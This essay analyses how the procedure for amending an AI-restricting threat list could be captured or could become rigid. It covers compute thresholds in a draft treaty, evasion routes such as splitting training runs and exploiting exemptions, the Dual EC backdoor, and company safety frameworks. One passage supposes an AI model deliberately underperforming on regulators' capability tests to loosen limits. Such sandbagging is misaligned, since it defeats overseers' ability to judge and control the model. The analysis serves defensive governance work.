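# Protecting the power to amend a civilizational defense's threat list

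## The threat list and the power to change it

A civilizational defense is a system that detects and stops activities dangerous to everyone, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or the creation of an AI that nobody can control. It works from a threat list, the written set of activities, substances, systems or thresholds that the defense treats as dangerous and acts against. The list has to be updated as technology changes, so somebody must hold the power to amend it. An adversary who gains that power can disable part of the defense without attacking it, and one who can only block amendments may achieve nearly as much by waiting for the list to go out of date.

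Few people have written about how to protect this power, so most of the useful evidence comes from related subjects: draft AI agreements, arms-control treaties, constitutions, cryptographic systems and the theory of voting.

### From active shields to limits on AI training

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described an early version of such a defense in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things atom by atom. He worried that "replicators", microscopic machines that could copy themselves, would spread out of control. He proposed an "active shield", an automated defense that would fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight bacteria. The shield would have to distinguish dangerous machines from harmless ones, so somebody would have to give it a description of what to attack.

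*7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a later book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, describes a shield with many owners. Sensors would collect encrypted data and reveal it only when some activity met criteria that the parties had agreed on beforehand. The parts of the shield would also watch one another, so that if one went rogue, the rest could overpower it. The chapter warns that greater power intensifies the race to capture it, and acknowledges a "great fear" that the shield is itself a permanent military takeover.

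Mutual watching catches a component that breaks the rules, but it does little about a change in the rules themselves. If somebody corrupts the agreed criteria, every component can enforce the corrupted version faithfully and none will look rogue to the others. The parties also can't avoid the problem by settling the criteria permanently, because people may judge the same technology differently and it may become more dangerous with use. The chapter illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that brings disaster. It adds that a ball may look gray to one person and silver to another, then darken as people handle it.

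Current proposals of this kind mostly concern AI, and they target computing power because it is the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily see. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory and one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. They compare eight proposals for international agreements. The proposals with a numerical limit would ban training above thresholds that range from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), a thousandfold difference. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose chips that enforce rules themselves. The power to update those rules could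 be held by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

Some of this is already law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which brings extra duties but no ban. Article 51(3) of the Act provides for updates to that number, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it specifies no formula for adjusting it. The great powers have agreed to much less and are a long way from a common list of banned activities. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments will set up a channel for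 handling AI-related incidents.

### One entry: training above 10^24 operations

Only drafts contain a list with actual wording. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods. The central entry in their draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 need neither.

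Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ban's threshold.

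The operation count stands in for a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit those abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, whereas anyone with access to the chips can count operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues more generally that a rule of the form "trained with fewer than X FLOP" may not capture the policy goal of preventing harmful capabilities. Such a rule can catch a harmless medical model or miss a dangerous model trained with fewer operations than the limit.

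A fixed limit on computing operations also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, the requirement would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run small enough to need no approval would then produce what 10^24 operations produce today. Their draft restricts AI research largely to slow this trend.

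An amender could greatly weaken the ban without changing the number, by redefining "training run" or changing how inspectors count operations. They could also expand the whitelist of techniques that developers may use above 10^22, or the carve-outs for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, which can permit runs larger than 10^24 under supervision.

Under the draft, a technical body proposes changes to the thresholds and definitions, and each member of an Executive Council can veto them. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. Either country can block any change, except one made under a short-lived emergency power held by the technical body's head. Revising the treaty's articles requires the Council's consensus.

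### Capture and rigidity

The list's amendment procedure is the set of rules governing who may change it, what approval they need and how fast they can act. Capture means gaining enough influence over that procedure to make it serve the captor instead of the people it protects. The captor need not hold office, since bribing or threatening officials, or controlling the experts they consult, may be enough. Rigidity is the opposite problem, in which the procedure fails to make warranted additions or removals.

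A procedure for amending the threat list can err by passing a change that harmfully weakens the defense or by blocking a warranted change. Either error can occur with an addition or a removal.

Removals from the threat list are the easier half of the problem. A government that wants its companies to compete might get the ban's threshold raised from 10^24 to 10^26 even though the danger hasn't changed. Or a Council member might block an exemption for a class of medical models, despite years of evidence that they are harmless, because it wants a concession on trade.

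A threat list fails in a familiar way when a new danger is never added. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would probably need an update if researchers found a way to build AI that relied less on specialized chips. If that update were blocked, the defense would be guarding the wrong thing. Less obviously, a new entry can also weaken a defense by wasting its effort or forbidding something it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find computing facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If the ban were extended far enough below that size, inspectors would have to search for installations that look like any other building. An adversary might also list a rival's harmless industry, or the research that inspectors rely on to improve their tools. Scher and colleagues worry about a milder case, in which overzealous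 officials impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

Change can therefore be warranted in either direction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for continuously renegotiating limits on computing clusters, tightening them if oversight disappoints or AI proves more dangerous than expected, and loosening them if oversight works well or the dangers shrink.

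Let *a* be the chance that a procedure passes a harmful proposal, and *b* the chance that it blocks a warranted one. A frozen list has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, while a list that anybody can edit has *a* close to 1 and *b* close to 0. Requiring more approvals usually lowers *a* and raises *b*, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. The goal is a procedure that treats harmful and warranted proposals differently, so that *a* falls without *b* rising as much.

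The consensus rule in the draft agreement lets either government block both a relaxing and a tightening of the thresholds. Scher and colleagues say the rule makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, which seems right, but the risk of a blocked tightening is easy to miss. If training keeps getting more efficient, a ban that nobody tightens gets weaker every year. A government that wanted to end the ban could therefore weaken it considerably by refusing to consent to anything new.

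### Lock-in and the endorsed route

Since amending the list is so risky, one option is to freeze it, possibly for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) concludes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would probably let people build institutions that last for millions of years. As one example, the paper says such an institution could preserve a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is a small threat list.

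They call a feature of the world very stable if it will very probably persist for a very long time. Lock-in, in their sense, happens to an important feature of humanity's long-term future at a particular moment. Before that moment, the feature's long-run outcome is notably uncertain. Afterwards it is much less uncertain, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. They contrast this with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, on which lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". That definition doesn't specify who is unable to make the change.

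Capturing the amendment procedure can lock in a threat list, just as freezing the list can. Suppose a faction controls the procedure so thoroughly that no one will ever dislodge it. The faction can rewrite the list whenever it likes, so in one sense the list is easy to change. But if the faction's aims are fixed, the list's long-run contents are no longer in much doubt, and Finnveden and colleagues would count that as lock-in. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one's current best guess forever from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen to a new argument.

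Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could lock in a set of rules. They would write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, store copies in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions have not strayed. The summary compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on what the US Constitution means. In the past, bad rules have often ended because something broke the regime behind them. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and internal revolt; Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A powerful defense run by loyal machines could prevent several of these at once, and whether that was excellent or disastrous would depend on whether its threat list was right.

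Finnveden and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which an institution is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They write that this seems plausibly good, but they spend only a paragraph on the idea and warn that it might need some of the same procedures that people would use to lock in particular values.

The legitimate way to change a civilizational defense's threat list is the amendment procedure, and an adversary will try to use it too. The better the defense withstands sabotage, invasion and drift, the more attractive the procedure becomes to an adversary, because it remains a way in. If a corrupt amendment passes by the proper steps, the defense enforces it just as it would an honest one. But removing the procedure altogether would make any mistake in the list permanent.

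### Who might try to capture the procedure

A state is the most obvious candidate to try to change the list. Scher and colleagues name two threats to their agreement: countries that stay outside it and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. Either sort of government might rather amend the list than cheat, since an amendment would make its project legal and end the inspections. A country outside the agreement would have to persuade or coerce someone with a vote, while a Council member already has a veto.

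A firm has a financial stake because a ban at 10^24 forbids it to train successors to products it already sells. It may also employ the people whose advice the technical body needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, a small pool for finding experts with no ties to the industry.

The Foresight Institute's warning about a race to capture power also applies directly to the people who run the defense. Outsiders can extort even honest officials. A faction inside the technical body might want to shorten the list to favour a patron, or lengthen it to enlarge its own authority.

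The last candidate is an AI system. Scher and colleagues fear systems that pursue their own goals and disempower people along the way, and a list that restricts AI would obstruct such a system. The system would not need a vote to get around those restrictions. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the technical body test models that developers train within the limits, and the results inform whether the thresholds should move. A model that deliberately did badly on those tests would make the limits look stricter than necessary. Developers could also train a model to do badly, and Petrie and colleagues call making evaluations robust against that a very difficult open problem.

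## How an adversary can weaken a list

Deleting an entry is the most obvious way to weaken a threat list, but usually the hardest. An adversary has at least five other ways, and several don't require a vote on the list itself.

### What each route requires

A company might want to train a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. To delete the ban, it would need consent from both the United States and China. Perhaps it could get that consent through money or intimidation, but everyone would see the entry disappear and many would ask why.

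A narrower definition could have the same effect and attract less attention. Suppose the rules count each training run separately. The company could split its project into ten stages of 3 × 10^23 operations, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. Every stage would need approval and monitoring, but none would fall under the ban. The company would need someone on the technical body to draft this definition and Council members who don't read it closely. If the counting method appears only in an inspectors' manual, the company may not need the Council.

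To win an exemption, the company needs a sympathetic case, and medicine has many. The Council might have excellent reasons to vote for a medical exemption. But officials then decide which models count as medical, and the company only has to convince them. It could train a general-purpose model on a lot of medical text and describe it as a diagnostic tool.

Blocking an addition takes less influence than any of these. Under the draft treaty, one veto is enough. Where q of n members must agree, a group of n - q + 1 can stop a change, so if seven of ten must agree, four can block. An adversary who can keep the proposal off the agenda doesn't need even those four. Delay also helps the adversary. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, by the end of a two-year delay in lowering a threshold, a run at the old limit can do what would have taken nine times as many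 operations at the start.

The adversary can also influence what the voters believe. Few diplomats can judge whether a new training method makes a threshold obsolete, so they have to ask experts. If the company employs those experts, or pays for the studies they read, honest officials may vote the way it wants because they trust its expertise and can't check its claims.

Control over appointments works more slowly but affects every later decision. On a seven-member technical panel where one seat opens each year, whoever fills the seats will have chosen a majority within four years. Leaving seats empty can also stop a panel from working. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body from 2017, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals, even though the organization's trade rules had not changed.

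A higher voting threshold would make it harder to delete the ban or rewrite its definitions in the treaty, but it would also make it easier to block amendments. It would do little to stop an adversary from weakening the ban through the manual, the interpretation of an exemption, the agenda, the advice or the appointments. An adversary who could rewrite the amendment procedure itself could weaken every entry at once.

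### Why narrow interests often win

The economist George Stigler tried to explain this kind of influence in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries try to acquire regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out competitors. The few firms in an industry each have a lot at stake, while millions of members of the public each lose a little.

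Suppose removing an entry would earn one company $1 billion and impose a risk worth $20 on each of 100 million people. The public would lose twice what the company gained. But the company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to get the entry removed, whereas hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $20. Each person has more at stake if the entry concerns an engineered pandemic, but one person's efforts will rarely change the outcome, so most people will still leave the work to others.

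Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the later research in *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006). Firms can influence regulators by means other than money. They usually know more about their own costs and technology than their regulators do, and they can profit by influencing what the regulators learn or report. Officials may also hope to work in the industry later, which could lead them to go easy on a future employer or to be tough to show off their skill.

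An AI company can offer both information and careers to the people who maintain a threat list without breaking the law. Still, the theory describes only a tendency. Governments sometimes regulate industries that object strongly, and the best-documented case of a captured technical list involves a government agency, not a firm.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes lists of approved cryptographic methods. Because these lists name what is considered safe to use, adding a bad method to one works like wrongly exempting something from a threat list. In June 2006 NIST approved four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG or "Dual EC", almost certainly contained a back door that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, had put there.

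Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. They usually start with a small amount of true randomness and stretch it with a formula, so anyone who learns the formula's internal state can predict every number that follows. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the back door reveals that state.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding s copies of P gives the point sP. Computing sP from s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get from sP back to s. In each round, the generator starts with a secret state s, outputs most of the bits of the x-coordinate of sQ, and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

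Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see one output, work out sQ from it and multiply by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, so they can predict the generator's later output. The generator discards 16 bits of each x-coordinate, but that leaves at most 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities to try. Someone who doesn't know d can't do this, which makes the back door useful to a spy agency that wants to keep rivals out.

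NIST listed two of its own employees as the standard's authors. One of them, John Kelsey, acknowledged in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the NSA had provided Dual EC and that NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and had relied on the agency for it. In a draft of a parallel standard, Kelsey had written a note asking someone from the NSA or elsewhere to check the section because he had reached "the limit of my competence".

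In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that July, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that one could also generate Q openly, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the private key in Johnson's reply is the secret that opens the back door. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

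Others understood the attack well before NIST published the standard. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it in 2005 to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which was preparing the parallel standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. It said that other users could reasonably generate their own points. NIST added instructions for doing so but recommended against it. It also kept a rule that only products with the NSA's points could be certified, which made the option nearly useless to a company that needed certification.

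Outside researchers had meanwhile found a different flaw: the numbers Dual EC generated were biased. Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper about the bias in March 2006, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko described a stronger attack in May. The obvious repair was to output far fewer bits in each round, which would also have closed the back door, but NIST approved Dual EC in June without reducing the bias.

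A revision in March 2007 then made the back door work better. In the 2006 version, users could mix extra input into the state, which often stopped an attacker from following it. The revision restored the attack by adding one more update at the end of each request. The official reason was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and more efficient change that would have fully protected them. A Council member approving such an amendment to a threat list would see one extra step and a respectable reason for it.

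The public warning came in August 2007, in Shumow and Ferguson's *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret number, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They did not accuse NIST of anything deliberate, since they did not know how the original Q had been chosen. They suggested two simple fixes, discarding more bits or generating a new random Q for each use.

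NIST told one critic, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the "secret numbers" or ever would. This put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nobody outside the NSA could prove that the agency knew d unless the number leaked, but NIST could have removed most of the doubt by openly choosing a new Q. Suspicion should grow when a proposer resists an easy change that would settle it.

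Dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, though most cryptographers assumed it was dead by the end of 2007. The security company RSA had made it the default in its BSAFE product, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal to do so. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others later tested how well the back door worked in practice by substituting points whose secret they knew. A small research cluster recovered the state from a secure web connection in under three seconds against one version of BSAFE and in about an hour against another.

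### What came out in 2013, and what NIST changed

In September 2013 Ball, Borger and colleagues reported jointly for the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica on classified documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The NSA was spending more than $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. Its memos appeared to confirm that it had engineered the weakness in the 2006 standard. In one, the agency wrote that "eventually, N.S.A. became the sole editor". It had also pushed the standard on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse".

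The ISO episode shows that an author can shape a standard without controlling the voters. In 2003 ISO had its own draft standard for generating random numbers, which did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, already in ISO's format, that contained Dual EC. Two years later ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

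Richard George, a former NSA technical director, defended the agency in 2014. He said it had wanted Dual EC for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to pick their own points. The certification rule and the payment to RSA are hard to reconcile with that account. George also said that nobody had met his challenge to generate their own points and carry out the attack in practice, but Bernstein and colleagues had published their experiments the month before. The Director of National Intelligence's office responded to the disclosures more generally, saying that countering adversaries' encryption was part of the intelligence agencies' job. The people involved may well have believed that they were protecting the public. But the NSA was also responsible for protecting American communications, and it was advising a body whose only interest was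 supposed to be strong cryptography.

A back door can also serve someone other than its maker. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which sells network security equipment, disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruder had made the software's encryption breakable just by replacing a few constants in a generator based on Dual EC. An adversary who finds a loophole in a threat list may likewise be able to use it, whatever the author intended.

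NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the 2013 reports appeared, more than six years after the public warning. In April 2014 it removed Dual EC from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and it announced the final version without the algorithm the following year (NIST, 2015). Public review had found the weakness, but nothing in the procedure required NIST to act on it.

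An outside advisory board told NIST in July 2014 that it must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". NIST (2015) responded with an extra $6 million for its work on cryptography, partly to hire its own experts. It promised to review its standards regularly and to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also created an appeals process, but people could appeal only over whether NIST had followed its procedures, not over the quality of a standard. Future standards would list every co-author, whereas NIST had previously put some NSA co-authors in the acknowledgements. NIST set out the final rules in a March 2016 process document, which is due for review every five years.

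Kelsey thought that these procedural changes might help but were mostly not enough. He put more weight on independent expertise, a different relationship with the NSA and recognizing that well-funded attackers target standards bodies from inside. That seems right. The editing committee had received the warnings and minimized them, one of its members championed Dual EC, and its records were so poor that NIST later struggled to reconstruct what had happened. Publishing every comment makes it harder to ignore one quietly, but it doesn't help officials who can't tell which comments are correct.

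### The curve seeds

The NSA had supplied another set of unexplained numbers a few years earlier, which now appear not to have been rigged. In 2000 NIST published a group of standard elliptic curves that became very widely used for digital signatures. Each curve came from a 20-byte "seed". Anyone could check that a seed produced its curve by running it through a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is impractical to reverse. But nobody outside the NSA could tell where the seeds had come from. The agency could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

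The best available story about the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke sentence about himself and a colleague and then forgotten the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed in October 2026 that the NSA had instead used an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the seeds with his own version of the program. The seed for P-256 came from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

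Valsorda used this to work out how much freedom the NSA could have had. If it could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 2^30. The best-known theory of how the agency might have rigged the curves required about 2^70, a trillion times as many. The NSA could still have picked a curve with a weakness that affected one curve in a billion, but researchers would probably have discovered a flaw that common in 25 years, and few specialists had worried about the curves anyway. The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, though, and nobody has found a good reason why some are missing.

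Before anyone knew these answers, the two cases looked similar to outsiders because in both, the NSA provided numbers without saying how it had chosen them, and NIST put them in a standard. Very probably, only one of the sets was a trap. The lack of explanation helped hide the probable trap for years and kept the other set under suspicion for a quarter of a century. A few lines of documentation in 1997 could have prevented most of that suspicion. Kelsey similarly points out that P and Q in Dual EC could have been chosen in a way that proved nobody knew a back door, and that NIST's standards already had a mechanism for this, which apparently no one ever used.

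Whoever proposes a change to a threat list should explain every choice in it, including the ones that look arbitrary. If they propose a threshold of 10^24 operations, they should say why they didn't choose 3 × 10^23, who suggested the number and what evidence they used. The explanation also has to leave them little room to choose the result. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses the problem from the saboteur's side and finds that the difficulty of planting a bad curve depends partly on what justification the public will accept. A designer who makes 20 choices, each with two defensible options, can produce about a million different results and plausibly justify any of them. It is much safer to fix the method before anyone knows what it will produce.

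Publishing the full explanation can be dangerous, for example when the threat is a genetic sequence that makes a virus more lethal. In that case the proposer could show the explanation to a few trusted reviewers and publish only a hash of it. Outsiders could not read the explanation, but if it became public later, they could use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it.

### Lists that companies write for themselves

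Several AI companies keep their own threat lists, usually called safety frameworks. In a framework, the company typically names dangerous abilities it will test for and states what it will do if a model has them. The company bound by the list also controls the procedure for amending it, so nobody needs to capture that procedure to weaken the list. The company may still have good reasons for a change, and it often knows better than anyone else whether a test works.

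OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would now track an ability only if it posed a plausible, measurable and new risk of severe harm, and if that harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations.

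Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI's reasons have some merit, since persuasion is difficult to measure and propaganda tends to do its damage gradually. But the change ended the 2023 framework's ban on releasing a model that still scored "high" on persuasion after OpenAI had added safeguards, whereas usage rules and investigations mostly apply once people already have the model. OpenAI also introduced the new criteria in the same revision that removed the entry, so outsiders can't tell whether the criteria led to the removal or the company chose them with the removal in mind. They would have had better evidence if OpenAI had adopted the criteria a year earlier and then applied them.

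Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

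Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw value in the greater openness but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. An entry can keep its exact wording and still lose most of its force if crossing the threshold no longer obliges anyone to stop. An adversary can therefore target the prescribed response as well as the entry and its definition.

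Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and a government that wanted to leave a treaty could make it too. Under a related provision in OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment and stays more protective than the rival. Each company can defend such a rule on its own, but if many adopt one, a single reckless developer could loosen all of their lists by releasing a dangerous system, without influencing anyone who has the power to amend them.

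## What it costs when a list cannot be changed

Stricter amendment rules would stop some of these attacks, but they would also stop repairs, which a list can need even when nobody is attacking it. For example, the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would weaken if the number stayed the same, and anyone can estimate how quickly.

### How fast a threshold ages

The threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cited may be too low an estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on the number of operations F in its training:

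C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra computing, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family share one set of training methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models from all developers, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who only wants to match last year's capability can therefore reduce log F by 0.297/0.168, which divides F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

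The treaty leaves runs below 10^22 operations alone, a hundredth of the size it bans. At the sixfold rate, progress closes that gap in

ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

If nobody changed the numbers, a developer could, without telling anyone, build a model as capable as those the treaty banned outright when governments signed it.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Time until 10^22 operations do the work of 10^24 | Limit that would be equally strict after five years |
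|---|---|---|
| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 years | 4 × 10^21 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues, most capable models) | 2.6 years | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Ninefold (Ho and colleagues, most efficient models) | 2.1 years | 1.7 × 10^19 |

The ninefold rate comes from tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. It may suit the treaty better, because a developer with a fixed allowance of operations would look for the most efficient method.

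None of these rates is well established. The central estimates for the three Llama families were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. At fiftyfold a year, the gap would close in 14 months. Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve equally fast for small and large runs, but did not have enough data to check this.

The uncertainty makes it hard to solve the problem in advance. Drafters could write an automatic sixfold annual cut into the treaty to avoid a yearly vote. But if the true rate were threefold, the ban would be 32 times stricter than intended after five years. Somebody has to be able to correct the schedule, and that person or body becomes a target.

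A lower number is also harder to enforce. The draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. To keep that rule equally strict at the sixfold rate, the Council would have to lower the limit to fewer than three chips after one year and less than half a chip after two. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be possible or right.

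The draft would restrict research as well as computing, because new methods can reduce the number of operations a model needs. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that any run above 10^22 operations used only methods from an approved list. The worry extends to sudden advances as well as steady ones. By one cited estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold. After a jump like that, the head of the technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

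Recent experience suggests that the restrictions on research would matter a great deal. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better methods could raise capability by about 0.3 points a year without any extra computing, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A limit on computing alone might leave about half of the progress untouched. But researchers who can't run large experiments will probably discover efficient methods more slowly, which may keep the limit effective for longer. Nobody has tried such a limit, though, and a discovery would be much easier to hide than a data center.

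### Harmless activities that stay banned

A fixed list can also keep an item that should be removed. Suppose a safe type of medical model needs 3 × 10^24 operations to train and would prevent 1,000 deaths in its first year of use. If its use grew by 20 percent a year, blocking an exemption for ten years would result in about 26,000 preventable deaths, with more than five times as many in the tenth year as in the first. Nobody can identify the patients whom an unbuilt model would have saved, so they and their families are unlikely to campaign for the exemption.

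At the sixfold rate, more efficient training could bring this model under the limit in about seven months without any exemption. But the treaty restricts research in order to prevent such efficiency gains. The better those restrictions work, the longer the medical model stays banned without an exemption, so the power to grant one matters more.

A ban on a named substance may never loosen, and better measurement can make it stricter. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbade any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists later learned to detect much smaller traces, so the ban reached foods whose risk had not changed. The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food. The National Research Council warned in 1987 that the clause could keep newer pesticides off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed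 on it.

The Environmental Protection Agency tried in 1988 to make an exception for negligible risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the wording did not allow one. Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996, 38 years after passing it. The rule was a reasonable precaution when nobody could say what dose was safe, but it provided no way to use better information without a new act of Congress.

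A deadlock can preserve both rules that are too strict and rules that are too loose. Members of the International Whaling Commission, for example, have blocked proposals to loosen its rules and proposals to tighten them.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, one of the first plans to control a dangerous technology, anticipated that its list of dangerous activities would have to be revised. In 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired its board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the dangerous ones, such as mining uranium and producing plutonium. Countries could carry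 on with the safe ones, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, under lighter supervision.

The consultants thought new knowledge would move activities across the line, so the Authority would have to reconsider the line from time to time. They also wanted the Authority to do its own research, because an agency that only policed other people's work would soon know less than those people and might not notice when the line needed to move.

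The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report was right to expect revisions, because it drew part of its line between safe and dangerous activities in the wrong place. It said that producers could "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in other isotopes, leaving the material useful for power but hard to turn into a bomb. This has held up well for uranium, and most power reactors today run on fuel too dilute for a weapon. It was much less true of plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb that used plutonium it classed as reactor-grade, and disclosed the test in 1977. A treaty that permanently adopted the 1946 line could have classed a route to the bomb as safe.

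The plan doesn't show whether such an authority could have resisted capture, because the Authority was never created. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Both superpowers would have had an obvious reason to seek control of a body that could move uranium mining or plutonium production from one category to the other.

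### What happens to rigid constitutions

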